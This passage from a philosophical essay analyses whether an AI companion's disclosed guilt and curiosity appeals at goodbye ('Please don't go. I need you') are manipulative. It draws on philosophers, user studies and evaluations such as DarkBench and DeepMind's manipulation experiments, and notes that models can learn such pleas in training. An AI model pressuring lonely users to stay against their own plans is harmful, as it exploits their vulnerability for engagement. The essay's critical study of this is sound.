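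Ivy's labelled plea also counts as manipulation under Barnhill's definition if it makes Owen feel guilty. Excessive guilt makes people put someone else's wishes before their own needs, which is typically not in their interest. The plea would still count even if the firm showed that staying made Owen less lonely. Barnhill thinks a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine manipulates him, even though he benefits. But her definition requires the influence to succeed, while Noggle's also covers attempts. A user who feels no guilt and stays only to say a polite goodnight has not fallen short of any ideal, so her definition does not count that user as manipulated. This may describe many people in the Jessie experiment, where guilt explained none of the extra time.

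The FOMO appeal is harder to classify, because curiosity usually serves people well. Barnhill uses the term "contextual weakness" for a trait that is normally harmless or even a strength but becomes a liability in a particular situation. Owen's curiosity is probably a contextual weakness late on a weeknight, but probably not on a long train journey with nothing to do, when the same message would not manipulate him.

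The firm sends the line to everyone, so on this account it would manipulate some users and not others depending on what they were doing that evening. The definition also relies on prior agreement about which responses are ideal. Barnhill thinks it is manipulative to bake cookies before showing a house to buyers, but not to put fresh cookies in a bakery window. That seems right because nearly everyone agrees that a pleasant smell is a good reason to buy a cookie and a poor reason to buy a house. People agree much less about how strongly a companion's messages should affect someone who downloaded the app for company.

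### Engaging reflection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein avoids the question of ideal emotions. On his definition, which Klenk quotes, influence is manipulative to the degree that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" the target's ability to reflect and deliberate.

Disclosure matters more under this definition than under any of the others. The plea alone targets a feeling, and only the notice gives Owen much to think about. If the plea and the notice count as a single message, the firm has appealed to his reflection, and it isn't obvious what more it could have told him. If they count as separate messages, the plea still bypasses reflection and the notice is only an attempt to repair the damage. The definition doesn't settle how to count them. It treats manipulation as a matter of degree, so it clearly supports only the claim that a labelled appeal is less manipulative than an unlabelled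 one, provided the user stops to think about the label. Users may be less likely to do so with the FOMO appeal, because a curious person can type "what?" faster than they can read two sentences of explanation.

Read broadly, Sunstein's definition covers much of ordinary life. A harrowing film about texting while driving may contain no new information, and dressing up for a date gives the other person little to deliberate about. The word "sufficiently" has to exclude such cases. Klenk objects that the definition therefore depends on an unstated theory of which influences are appropriate, and adds that people often have good reasons for unreflective responses.

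Owen's case suggests the opposite problem. He may read the notice, think carefully, decide he ought to go to bed, and still stay because he feels guilty. The firm was counting on that guilt, which his reflection doesn't control. Yet it seems not to have manipulated him, because it fully engaged his reflection.

### Not caring about reasons

Klenk looks at what the influencer cares about. His definition of manipulative action has two conditions:

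- the influencer aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method; and
- the influencer disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A typical manipulator would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons at all. The disregard need not be conscious.

Owen learns from the fully disclosed plea that the firm earns money when he stays, which gives the firm a reason to want him there but doesn't give him a reason to stay. He also learns that the firm wrote the plea to make him feel guilty and that such pleas usually work, which are reasons to distrust it. The only apparent reason for him to stay is "I need you", which he knows is false.

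The user may have good reasons to stay. Perhaps talking calms him, or he won't sleep for another hour anyway. A firm that cared about such reasons could have its companion, Ivy, write, "You said yesterday that you sleep better after a chat." This firm sends everyone the same plea to stay because it works, so it is acting manipulatively on Klenk's account.

The firm might cite the notice, which it added voluntarily, as evidence that it cares about Owen's reasons. The notice does show some care that he understands what is happening, but Klenk's definition concerns reasons for doing what the influencer wants, and the notice reveals only reasons against. If Klenk widened the definition to include both kinds of reason, a scrupulous firm would be harder to classify, because it would give Owen good reasons to leave while using a method designed to outweigh them.

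The FOMO appeal may point to a real reason to stay, because the "one more thing" could be worth hearing. But a firm that cared about revealing that reason would have Ivy say, "Before you go, your dentist appointment is at nine." Owen could then go straight to bed, and the appeal would have failed to keep him talking. The technique depends on withholding the one fact that could give him a reason to stay, and the notice doesn't include that fact.

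Klenk's definition is broad. It covers parents who use whatever gets a small child to behave, officials who design choices to steer people toward healthier options, and any advertiser who picks a slogan only because it sells. It may even cover coercion. Klenk accepts this breadth because he wants a morally neutral term, and he suspects that manipulation is often permissible. As a result, calling Ivy's plea manipulative does not by itself criticize it. A critic would also have to explain why this careless influence is wrong when a parent's isn't.

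### Pressure short of coercion

Other accounts focus on how unpleasant it is to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, who say that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying to convince someone in good faith and instead puts calculated pressure on parts of that person's motivation that seem easy to manipulate. Coercion, by contrast, uses incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. According to the encyclopedia, Allen Wood and Marcia Baron also discuss forms of manipulation that seem to work by pressure. Most of these philosophers claim only that pressure is one kind of manipulation, so their accounts can identify an appeal as manipulative but can't rule out manipulation.

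The guilt appeal fits this description easily. The plea makes leaving more uncomfortable, and explaining the discomfort doesn't remove it. These accounts also work better than the others for users who stay to be polite, because someone who finds it awkward to leave after a plea is under pressure whether or not they feel guilty or make a mistake.

The FOMO appeal is less clearly pressure. If Owen leaves, he won't find out what Ivy wanted to say, but he may experience this more as temptation than as a penalty. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg ranked ways of influencing people by how forceful they are, and placed enticement below manipulation. If "one more thing" is enticement, then under these accounts the tactic that users resent would count as manipulation, but the one that kept people in the conversation longest might not.

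Baron also gives a broader account of manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in how, when and how much one tries to influence others. At the opposite extreme are people who won't try to stop a drunk friend from driving home. A companion that pleads at every goodbye plainly goes too far, and one that teases at every goodbye arguably does too. The encyclopedia points out that this account doesn't distinguish manipulation from other excesses. Someone who keeps pressing unwelcome but sound arguments on another adult has gone too far without manipulating anyone.

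### The friend who says "I'll miss you"

Pressure accounts also risk counting ordinary affection as manipulation. Suppose a friend visiting Owen says, as he gets up to go to bed, "I'll miss you when I go home tomorrow." The remark makes it slightly harder for him to leave the room. If any added discomfort is enough for manipulation, she has manipulated him, which is hard to believe.

A defender can reply that Kligman and Culver require manipulation to be calculated, and her remark isn't. Noggle can say that she believes a little regret is fitting, and Barnhill can say that Owen doesn't fall short of any ideal by feeling it. Sunstein's definition gives a less certain answer, because the remark appeals mainly to feeling but also tells Owen something true that he can think about. Under Klenk's definition, the answer depends on the speaker's attitude. If she only wants to say how she feels, she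 isn't trying to get Owen to do anything. If she wants him to stay up and makes the remark because their last evening together is a reason to, she is revealing that reason. But if she blurts it out hoping he will sit down again, without caring whether it reveals any reason, she meets both of Klenk's conditions, even though every word is sincere.

Cohen would be less troubled by that result. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that manipulation isn't bad in itself, and that people need it as a "social lubricant" that helps them cooperate and understand each other. On this view, some affectionate remarks may well be manipulative but harmless. Ivy's plea would still need its own defence, because even if manipulation is useful between friends, it may not be as useful when a firm does it.

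A companion firm may say that Ivy is only talking as a friend would. One way to test this is to suppose the friend also disclosed her purpose. She could add, "I'm telling you this because I'd like you to stay up a bit longer," and it would still be true that she will miss him, which gives him some reason to stay. Ivy's "I need you" has similar wording and may feel similar to receive, but the firm's notice removes the only reason the plea gave him to stay.

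Friends can also fail this test. If a friend, to be honest, would have to add "I say this every time because it makes you feel too guilty to leave," they are doing much the same thing as the firm.

### When a trained model writes the line

Owen's firm wrote its own appeals, but if a model learned to plead during training, perhaps nobody chose the words or even read them. This is a problem for *Manipulative Actions*, which defines manipulation by the intention behind it, partly so that people can tell whether they are manipulating someone. A language model may have no view about how guilty Owen should feel, and a firm that has never looked at its chatbot's farewells has no view about the one he received.

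The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a system that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases engagement. Whether this system manipulates users depends on whether manipulation requires intention. Barnhill's 2014 definition appears not to require it, but then a grieving neighbour who unintentionally makes someone feel too guilty could count as a manipulator. Requiring intention, and concluding that the system doesn't manipulate, would reward firms for not reading what their models write. A compromise is to say that technology can manipulate in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like", which describes the effect on users but leaves open who is responsible.

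It seems better for a definition to require less intent. Baron thinks a manipulator needs only "a combination of intent and recklessness", meaning that they intend to get someone to do what they want and are reckless about how they do it. In an example from Kate Manne, Joan sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. She seems to be manipulating them into feeling guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to. A firm that trains a model to lengthen conversations, and never checks how the model does it, fits Baron's description well. It also fits Klenk's, because the firm wants people to stay and keeps whatever methods work, whether or not they reveal reasons to stay.

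Noggle's approach could be extended in the same direction. Dunstan extends it to cover "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A parallel extension to emotions would cover a firm that doesn't care whether the guilt its chatbot causes is fitting. Such a firm could easily test how its chatbot responds when users leave by sending it a few hundred goodbye messages.

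Full disclosure removes much of this difficulty, because a firm can't truthfully tell users what a message does unless it has found out. Suppose a firm admits that its model has learned an effective plea and still uses it. If the firm keeps the plea because it works, it now intends the effect, no matter who or what wrote the words. If it has tried to remove the plea and failed, it doesn't intend the effect, but it may be reckless, depending on how hard it has tried and why it still offers the chatbot.

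The table applies each account to the two fully disclosed appeals, assuming the firm wrote them and the user has read the notice.

| What makes influence manipulative | Is the guilt appeal manipulation? | Is the FOMO appeal manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to lead someone into a mistake (Noggle) | Yes, unless the firm sincerely thinks the guilt is fitting | Yes, if the firm is trying to make a trifle seem important or get users to act against their own judgement |
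| Causing a lapse that typically, or in this situation, isn't in the person's interest (Barnhill) | Yes, if the user feels unfitting guilt | Only if curiosity works against the user in that situation |
| Failing to engage reflection sufficiently (Sunstein) | Less so than without the notice, and perhaps not at all | The same, but the user may reply before reflecting |
| Not caring whether the method reveals reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Yes, because the firm withholds the possible reason |
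| Pressure short of coercion (Wood, Baron) | Yes | Doubtful, because it may be only temptation |

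## One concept of manipulation or several

Philosophers who disagree about whether a firm manipulates Owen with a fully disclosed plea would agree that a con artist manipulates people. This pattern makes sense if "manipulation" covers several things that usually occur together but don't in the case of the disclosed plea.

"Heavy" is a word of this kind. An object's mass is how much matter it contains, while its weight is the force with which gravity pulls on it:

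weight = mass × strength of gravity

Gravity is almost equally strong everywhere on the Earth's surface, so a suitcase with more mass also weighs more, and travellers don't have to say which they mean by "heavy". On the Moon, gravity is about a sixth as strong. An astronaut with a mass of 60 kilograms still has that mass there, but their weight drops from about 590 newtons (the unit of force) to about 100. Whether the astronaut has become less heavy depends on whether "heavy" refers to mass or weight, and analysing the word would not settle which.

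Some measuring instruments rely on a fixed ratio between weight and mass. A bathroom scale responds to weight but displays kilograms, the unit of mass. This works on Earth, but on the Moon the scale would show about 10 kilograms for a 60-kilogram astronaut.

### Four features that usually go together

Suppose a fraudster phones an elderly woman, pretends to be her grandson, and says he has been arrested and needs bail money. He hides who he is and what he wants, and he makes her believe something false. He misuses a vulnerability, since her love and panic keep her from checking the story. He also gains at her expense.

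These four features tend to occur together for practical reasons. People guard against losses they can see coming, so someone who wants to gain from another person's loss usually has to hide it. A false belief can hide it well, and a frightened or lonely person is less likely to look closely. The link is strongest for tricks, because people normally resist a trick once they see it, as the woman would by hanging up if her real grandson walked in during the call.

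An emotional appeal can break this link because it can work even on someone who recognizes the tactic, as with Janice's guilt about her holiday. A person who relies on guilt therefore has less need to hide what they are doing, though hiding it may still help, since people often resent pressure they can see.

### Changing one feature at a time

Some invented versions of Owen's evening with Ivy separate the features. In the grid, "hidden" means that Owen can't easily tell that the firm is trying to influence him, or how.

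| Case | Hidden? | False belief? | Misuses a vulnerability? | Firm gains at Owen's cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fake girlfriend:** Owen thinks Ivy is a woman he met online. She begs him to stay, and he loses sleep while the firm earns money. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Half-honest firm:** The firm tells him that it wrote the plea to make him feel guilty and earn money, but lets him believe that Ivy has feelings. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
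| **Late warmth:** Owen knows Ivy is an AI. Her messages grow warmer near his bedtime because the firm has found that this keeps lonely users up. He never notices. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **False price:** The firm says tonight's chat is free, then charges him for it. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Kind lie:** Owen thinks Ivy is a woman. She says she will worry all night unless he goes to bed. He gets the sleep he needs, and the firm earns nothing. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
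| **Dimming screen:** The app slowly dims its screen after eleven to make him sleepy. He doesn't notice, and he sleeps well. | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Fully disclosed guilt appeal:** Owen reads and believes the whole notice, feels guilty and stays up too late. | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The fake girlfriend, the half-honest firm and the late warmth all sound like manipulation. So does the kind lie, though some people would forgive it. The false price is more naturally called fraud. The dimming screen is hidden but harmless, and hardly seems manipulative.

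A common real example of influence that people may not notice is a default, an option that takes effect unless someone changes it. In *Experiencing default nudges*, Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström (2024) ran three experiments with 2,083 people and found that participants made more choices that benefited others when those choices were the default. Critics think such "nudges" infringe on people's autonomy, but even someone who agrees would probably consider a charity default very different from the fake girlfriend.

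Of the four features, misuse of a vulnerability fits these verdicts best. Every case that sounds like manipulation has it, and the false price and the dimming screen don't. By that standard, the fully disclosed guilt appeal counts as manipulation. But seven invented cases are not much evidence, and "misuse" still needs a definition that separates it from mere use. The definitions based on mistakes, reasons and pressure are different attempts to provide one.

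### What ordinary people count as manipulation

Philosophers' verdicts on such cases may not match other people's. The most direct evidence comes from *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025), which asked 164 British adults to imagine someone talking them into something they were reluctant to do, such as handing over money or stealing from their employer. The participants rated 40 techniques on a single scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). They also rated, from 1 to 7, how harmful each technique was and how well it hid the speaker's intentions.

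Participants who placed the techniques nearer the coercive end also tended to rate them as more harmful (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match). They did not tend to rate them as more hidden (−0.05). The averages for individual techniques are more revealing:

| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Harmful | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being friendly and helpful | 2.96 | 2.11 | 5.06 |
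| Reminding someone that something is scarce | 3.29 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| Persistence | 4.17 | 4.02 | 2.34 |
| Making someone feel guilty | 4.49 | 4.56 | 3.13 |
| Threats | 6.60 | 6.17 | 1.71 |

People thought friendliness hid the speaker's intentions better than any other technique, but they placed it on the persuasion side. They found guilt fairly easy to see through and placed it slightly beyond manipulation, towards coercion. Scarcity is the technique closest to a FOMO appeal, and its lower scores fit the finding by De Freitas and colleagues that users resent "one more thing" much less than a guilt appeal.

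Because manipulation sits in the middle of the scale, it could be the most hidden kind of influence without producing any overall correlation, if persuasion and coercion were both more open. That would be consistent with the covertness thesis, but the four techniques closest to the midpoint were not very hidden. They were persistence, reminding people of their commitments, making them feel altruistic, and treating them as though they were already doing what the speaker wanted, and their scores for hiding ran from 2.34 to 4.10. A more serious limitation is that Muir and colleagues gave participants dictionary definitions of all three words and made them use one scale, so nobody could say that a technique was both manipulative and coercive.

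In a smaller study, *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, Dekker (2024) showed 100 Dutch people a made-up campaign that used social norms to influence their energy use. People who found the campaign more covert also tended to think that it used trickery and bypassed their reasoning, with correlations between these three ratings of about 0.54 to 0.57. Each rating was also correlated with seeing the campaign as manipulative, but when Dekker analysed the possible causes together, only bypassed reasoning still predicted this, and only narrowly.

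Participants who saw a version of the campaign that gave no reasons for its goal rated it as more covert, but not more manipulative. Yet when participants explained in their own words what manipulation was, they often mentioned trickery and hiding. People may describe manipulation by its typical features but judge a particular case by something else, just as someone might define a bird as an animal that flies and still recognise a penguin as a bird. These findings are only suggestive, because the study is a master's thesis that used a convenience sample of mostly well-educated people and measured bypassed reasoning with just two questions.

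*Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs* collected examples from 961 people of times when they suspected that someone had manipulated them without their awareness. Marketing was the most common setting, at 45%. Participants generally thought they had kept some free choice, which suggests that people don't need to see an influence as irresistible to call it manipulation. Because the study asked only about hidden influence, it can't show whether hiding matters to people.

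None of these studies tested a companion AI's farewell plea. An experiment could show people the same plea with and without an honest notice, and ask each group whether the firm had manipulated the user. Until someone runs it, the best reading of the evidence is that ordinary people don't think influence has to be hidden to be manipulative, and that harm and interference with reasoning affect their judgements more than hiding does.

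### What tests of AI systems look for

Researchers who test AI systems have to turn the word into something they can score. An early attempt is Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, who were concerned that systems might learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. They described four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation vary:

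- **Incentives:** the system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would earn it more reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This makes no claim about whether it has a mind.
- **Covertness:** this is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
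- **Harm:** one way to assess this is to ask whether the person would have been better off without the system's action.

Misusing a vulnerability is not on the list, although it fits the grid's cases best. Carroll and colleagues don't give the four dimensions equal weight. They write that covertness "seems likely to be a prerequisite" for manipulation, because a person who is aware of an influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't.

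Owen knows what the plea is for, but he stays while wishing he were in bed, so he hardly assents to it in any meaningful way. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of coercion as limiting someone's acceptable choices to a single option, and Owen can close the app whenever he likes. An open guilt appeal is therefore neither persuasion nor coercion, and Carroll and colleagues' prerequisite for manipulation rules that out too.

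*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which builds on their framework, accepts that more covertness will on average mean more manipulation and calls covertness a good proxy measure, but warns that the proxy can fail for guilt trips. A test that looks for hiding is therefore reliable only where manipulation and covertness occur together.

Newer tests differ in how far they depend on this connection. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) depends on it heavily. In these Google DeepMind studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered questions about public policy, finance or health. Some discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, while a comparison group read information cards. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques with some participants, but they gave it a covert goal in every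 conversation, so the experiments can't show how well an announced goal would work. The paper defines manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy, and as getting around a person's ability to reason. Ivy's labelled plea is honest and transparent but still tries to get around Owen's reasoning, so it fits half of that definition.

The same research does give a good reason to measure manipulative techniques and their effects separately. Akbulut and colleagues counted how often the model used such techniques and measured how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the techniques did not consistently predict the amount of change, which a single manipulation score would have concealed.

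*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to companion AI. It is a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models, with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern. One kind, "user retention", covers a chatbot's attempts to befriend people, "especially in ways that misrepresent the chatbot's nature". Fourteen models, all now old, did this in 77% of their replies on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

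The word "especially" means that misrepresentation isn't required, so this category might cover "Please don't go. I need you" even with an honest notice below it. It would probably miss "I want to say one more thing", which isn't an attempt to befriend the user. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may not cover nagging or "confirmshaming", in which a design makes people feel ashamed to decline an offer. Both are usually done openly, and confirmshaming is closely related to the guilt appeal.

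Tests that score what a companion does, whether or not the user sees through it, are less likely to miss an open appeal. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, for example, coders looked for six tactics, none of which has to be hidden. *INTIMA* (2025) uses 368 prompts to test whether a model's replies reinforce companionship or maintain boundaries. Ivy's plea would presumably count as reinforcing companionship, while the notice might count as maintaining a boundary. But a friendly "I enjoyed our chat" could also count as reinforcing companionship, so a high score needn't mean that a model pressures anyone.

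*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) lists "manipulative engagement" as one of five risks, alongside others such as emotional over-attachment and social isolation. It has 18 prompts for each risk and ten harmless ones for comparison. Each conversation lasts only one round, so the test can't detect a companion that accepts a user's first goodbye but starts pleading with them to stay days later. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses longer interactions, in Chinese and English, and separates the substance of a reply from its warmth. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom despite being the most immersive. This suggests that warmth isn't a reliable sign of good companionship, but a low score for substance doesn't show whether a companion pressures people who want to leave.

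A suggestion by Carroll and colleagues about social media may offer a better way to detect open appeals. They proposed asking people how much time they would like to spend on a platform in the coming month, and having the platform take the answer into account. A tester could ask Owen in the afternoon when he wants to log off and compare his answer with when he does. The gap would be the same size whether or not he understood the plea. A gap wouldn't prove manipulation, since he might have changed his mind for a good reason, but one that appears only when Ivy pleads would be hard to dismiss.

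### Three ways to use the word

One option is to keep covertness in the definition and call open cases something else, such as emotional pressure. This preserves a word for influence that leaves people unaware of their own reasons. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that a test for hidden influence wrongly includes some harmless influences and leaves out some important forms of manipulation. Requiring other features as well, such as misuse of a vulnerability, would exclude cases like the dimming screen but would still leave out the open cases. A firm could reduce its chatbot's manipulation score from high to zero by adding an honest notice to every plea, even if users felt just as guilty and stayed just as long.

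Defenders could answer that the notice is a real improvement, and that a separate test for emotional pressure would catch the problems the notice doesn't fix. That would work if someone built the second test and people took it as seriously as the first. The danger is that open pressure would get far less attention than whatever is called "manipulation".

Dropping covertness avoids this problem and fits how the British participants rated guilt. But a single score would then treat an Owen who thinks Ivy is a real woman much like an Owen who has read the notice. The difference matters because the deceived Owen doesn't know there is a firm to complain about. Researchers would also have to choose among rival definitions, which differ on the FOMO appeal and sometimes on a friend's sincere "I'll miss you".

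The remaining option is to report each feature separately. For Ivy's plea, a tester would report what users knew about it, what they falsely believed, which feelings it relied on, and how long they stayed past their intended bedtime. People who disagree about what counts as manipulation could still agree on these findings.

The comparison with physics has limits. Mass and weight each have a unit, and a simple equation connects them, but there is no unit for misusing someone's loneliness. Testers would still have to judge that and explain how they did so. Firms could also advertise whichever result made them look best. And a list of results isn't enough to determine whether a message is acceptable. But doctors measure blood pressure and cholesterol separately and still decide who needs treatment, and they would decide less well if they had only the average of the two.

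For testing AI systems, separate reporting is the best of the three. In everyday speech, there is little reason to stop calling an open guilt trip manipulative, as long as nobody assumes the word also means "hidden". If Ivy's firm added its notice, the results for hiding and false belief should improve immediately, but its users might still go to bed just as late. A separate figure for bedtimes would show this.

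## Exploitation, consent and whether disclosure removes the wrong

A firm whose users stay up late after an open plea can answer that nobody tricked them and nobody stopped them from closing the app. If Owen reads the notice under Ivy's "Please don't go. I need you" and then chats for another twenty minutes, that is his own business. This defence works whatever "manipulation" means, because it claims that Owen has agreed to the plea. It has four steps:

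1. Owen knows what the plea is for and how it works.
2. Someone who knows this can refuse.
3. Someone who can refuse and stays anyway has consented.
4. Consent removes the wrong.

People accept similar reasoning about boxing matches and ghost trains. But knowing about something, being able to refuse it and consenting to it are different. A passenger who learns after the doors close that his train won't stop at his station knows what will happen but can't refuse it. A woman who walks home along a street known for pickpockets knows the risk and could take another route, but she hasn't consented to having her purse stolen.

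### Knowing and being able to refuse

The first step is easy to grant for a user who has just read the whole notice, but less clear for one who read it in March and has scrolled past it every night since, because the knowledge helps only if the user remembers it when the plea arrives. Suppose Owen does remember it.

Owen can obviously refuse in one sense, since closing the app takes one tap. In another sense, he can refuse only if he is able to act on his own judgement that he should go to bed, and people vary in this ability. Most people can get up when the alarm rings, yet many press the snooze button knowing the consequences. Knox and colleagues distinguish first-order from second-order agency with the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. Giving the smoker a cigarette serves the first wish but works against the second. The firm's conduct is harder to defend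 than this, because Owen has just said that he is leaving, so his immediate choice and his longer-term aims agree until the plea arrives.

The second step may be false for a few users, such as the woman whose companion threatened suicide. But the short stays in the Jessie experiment suggest that most people can resist an ordinary plea.

The defence also fails to cover users who refuse, since consent could at most excuse the firm's treatment of those who stay. Suppose Owen's neighbour Priya gets the same plea and closes the app. She did not consent, yet the firm has made her feel guilty about going to bed, just as it did with Owen. If that was wrong, it wronged her too. Similarly, if a shop sounded a loud alarm at anyone who left without buying something, and a sign on the door explained why, the customers who walked out anyway would have the clearest complaint.

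### Staying and consenting

Consent is a kind of permission that turns what would have been trespassing into a visit. It normally has to come before the act and cover that act, and Owen's decision to stay does neither. He decides when the plea is already on his screen, so his decision can't have permitted the firm to send it. By staying he agrees to more conversation, not to being made to feel guilty. Many people who keep typing don't even agree to more conversation, as when participants answered Jessie by repeating their goodbye.

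The third step may also be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation notes that medical ethicists widely believe manipulation undermines consent. If a surgeon gets a patient to agree to an operation by making her feel guilty about wasting the hospital's time, the surgeon shouldn't rely on her agreement. Similarly, if Ivy's plea is manipulative, the firm can't justify the plea by pointing to the agreement it produced.

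A defender could find consent in Owen's opening the app again the next evening, when he already knows what Ivy does at bedtime. This is better evidence than anything he does at half past eleven, but it shows only that he prefers Ivy with the pleas to no Ivy at all. A tenant who renews the lease on a cold flat hasn't agreed that the landlord may leave the boiler broken. The firm can find out whether Owen agrees to the pleas by offering him Ivy with and without them.

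### Choosing a clingy companion in advance

Some people would choose to have a companion plead with them to stay. Suppose Nadia creates a companion called Marek and writes in his description that he is jealous, dramatic and hates it when she leaves. At midnight she types "I have to go", and Marek begs her to stay. She enjoys these scenes. Her consent is much better than Owen's because she gave it beforehand, nobody pressed her for it, and it was for exactly this behaviour.

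But Nadia has now made two choices, one when she created Marek and one at midnight. Philosophers often discuss conflicts like this through the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. The sailors were right to follow the earlier order because Ulysses expected the song to distort his judgement. Perhaps Marek's begging resembles the song, but nothing of the kind has distorted Nadia's judgement when she says goodbye, so the sailors' reason for following the earlier choice doesn't apply to her.

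The encyclopedia describes a woman, Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. This seems justified on balance, though another way would have been better. Irving is helping Tonya do what she decided when she was thinking clearly. In both stories, the choice that better reflects the person's own aims should govern, and the order of the choices matters little. A plea at bedtime usually works against that choice.

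Nadia's earlier choice still has value. Wrestlers agree to let an opponent hold them down, but they also agree that tapping the mat ends the hold. People who consent in advance to something unpleasant usually need a way to stop it, because they can't foresee how it will feel or what else will be happening at the time. When Nadia says "I have to go", the model may not be able to tell whether it's a line in the story or a remark about her last bus. The firm could give her a button that ends the scene with a short goodnight from Marek. Until she presses it, his begging is what she asked for. If he continues after that, the firm is ignoring her withdrawal of consent.

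Owen wanted company and never asked for the pleas that came with it. He may have ticked a box when he installed the app, but that consent would have to cover hundreds of evenings he couldn't picture, and it is too vague to override a plain "I'm going to bed". Some attempts to change his mind are still acceptable, as a friend may reasonably ask "Are you sure?" But a firm that wants to press him further needs a justification other than his sign-up.

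Owen can also use an earlier choice to protect a later one. If he switches off emotional goodbyes at noon, the firm should leave them off at half past eleven that night, even if it infers from its data that he would probably respond to one.

### Consent under loneliness

Loneliness alone doesn't make consent invalid. If it did, lonely people couldn't validly join a choir to meet others or accept an invitation to dinner. Greater needs don't invalidate consent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a doctor who offers life-saving surgery for a reasonable fee. The patient agrees only because her life is in danger, but the doctor does nothing wrong.

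When one party is in need, the other can impose worse terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a later version of the same entry, recounts an example John Locke gave in 1661. Anchors normally sell for 100 pounds, but a seller charges 5,000 to the captain of a ship in distress. The captain knows the price and why it is so high. He agrees to it, and he is better off than if his ship had sunk, but Locke still considered the sale unjust. The seller could truthfully disclose that he was charging fifty times the usual price because the captain was desperate, but the captain would still have to pay 5,000 pounds.

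### How exploitation can be open and agreed

Locke's seller exploits the captain. Alan Wertheimer, who wrote the earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry with Matt Zwolinski, understood exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. The entry distinguishes exploitation that harms the victim from exploitation that benefits both sides, and cases where the victim has validly consented from cases where they haven't. Its standard example of mutual benefit is a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $30 after a blizzard. A customer who values a shovel at $40 that morning gains by buying one. If the shop exploits her, it does so by taking too much of the benefit.

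This account applies to farewell appeals if the user's time counts as the price. Owen gives the firm his evening in exchange for company. But a fair price is hard to define, and Wertheimer and Zwolinski admit that every account of fair transactions has problems. Locke thought the fair price was the market rate, so a merchant could charge more for corn in a town near famine, where everyone paid the higher price, but could not single out one desperate buyer. By this standard, a plea sent to every user is less clearly exploitative than one the firm sends only to users whose messages suggest that they are lonely.

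A better standard for time may be what the user would agree to when nobody is pressing him. If Owen says in the afternoon that an hour with Ivy is about right, and her pleas regularly stretch it to an hour and a half, the last thirty minutes are like the extra $15 for the shovel. He may still be glad to have the app. This standard is rough, since people also stay longer than they planned at good parties, but it doesn't depend on whether he has read the notice.

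Robert Goodin, whom the entry quotes, locates the wrong in the duty that the stronger party neglects. For Goodin, exploitation violates "the moral norm of protecting the vulnerable". He lists four conditions that make it possible to exploit someone's dependence:

- the relationship is unequal;
- the weaker party needs what the stronger one supplies;
- the weaker party depends on this particular supplier; and
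- the supplier has discretion over whether to provide it.

If Ivy is the only company Owen has, he meets all four conditions. The firm can manage without him, and it decides how Ivy behaves. He can't easily move to a competitor, because another app wouldn't have his history with her. A student with plenty of friends who chats with a companion on the bus probably doesn't meet the second or third condition. On Goodin's account, the same plea may exploit Owen but only irritate the student.

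Some users seem to depend on a particular companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. Feeling close to a companion makes it harder to replace, even for users who have other people in their lives.

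The third and simplest account comes from Wood's *Exploitation* (1995), which holds that to exploit a person is to use them by taking advantage of a vulnerability. Wood doesn't define this as wrong, but people usually object to it because they consider it shameful to do and degrading to undergo. Whether the exchange is fair matters less on this view. Even if the extra twenty minutes did Owen good, the firm obtained them by using his guilt.

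Wood's account is also the broadest, so it has to explain why exploiting a weakness is sometimes acceptable. The encyclopedia mentions a chess player who exploits a gap in an opponent's defence. Nobody condemns this, probably because both players have agreed to look for each other's weaknesses and both can exploit them. Nadia's arrangement with the firm behind Marek is a little like this, at least as long as she can end the scene. Owen has made no such agreement and has no comparable way to exploit the firm.

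None of these three accounts requires the exploiter to hide anything. Joel Feinberg, another philosopher quoted in the entry, says that exploitation can occur despite "fully voluntary consent". Taking something with the owner's consent isn't theft, but consent doesn't make an unfair bargain fair. So the fourth step of the firm's defence would fail even if Owen had consented to the plea.

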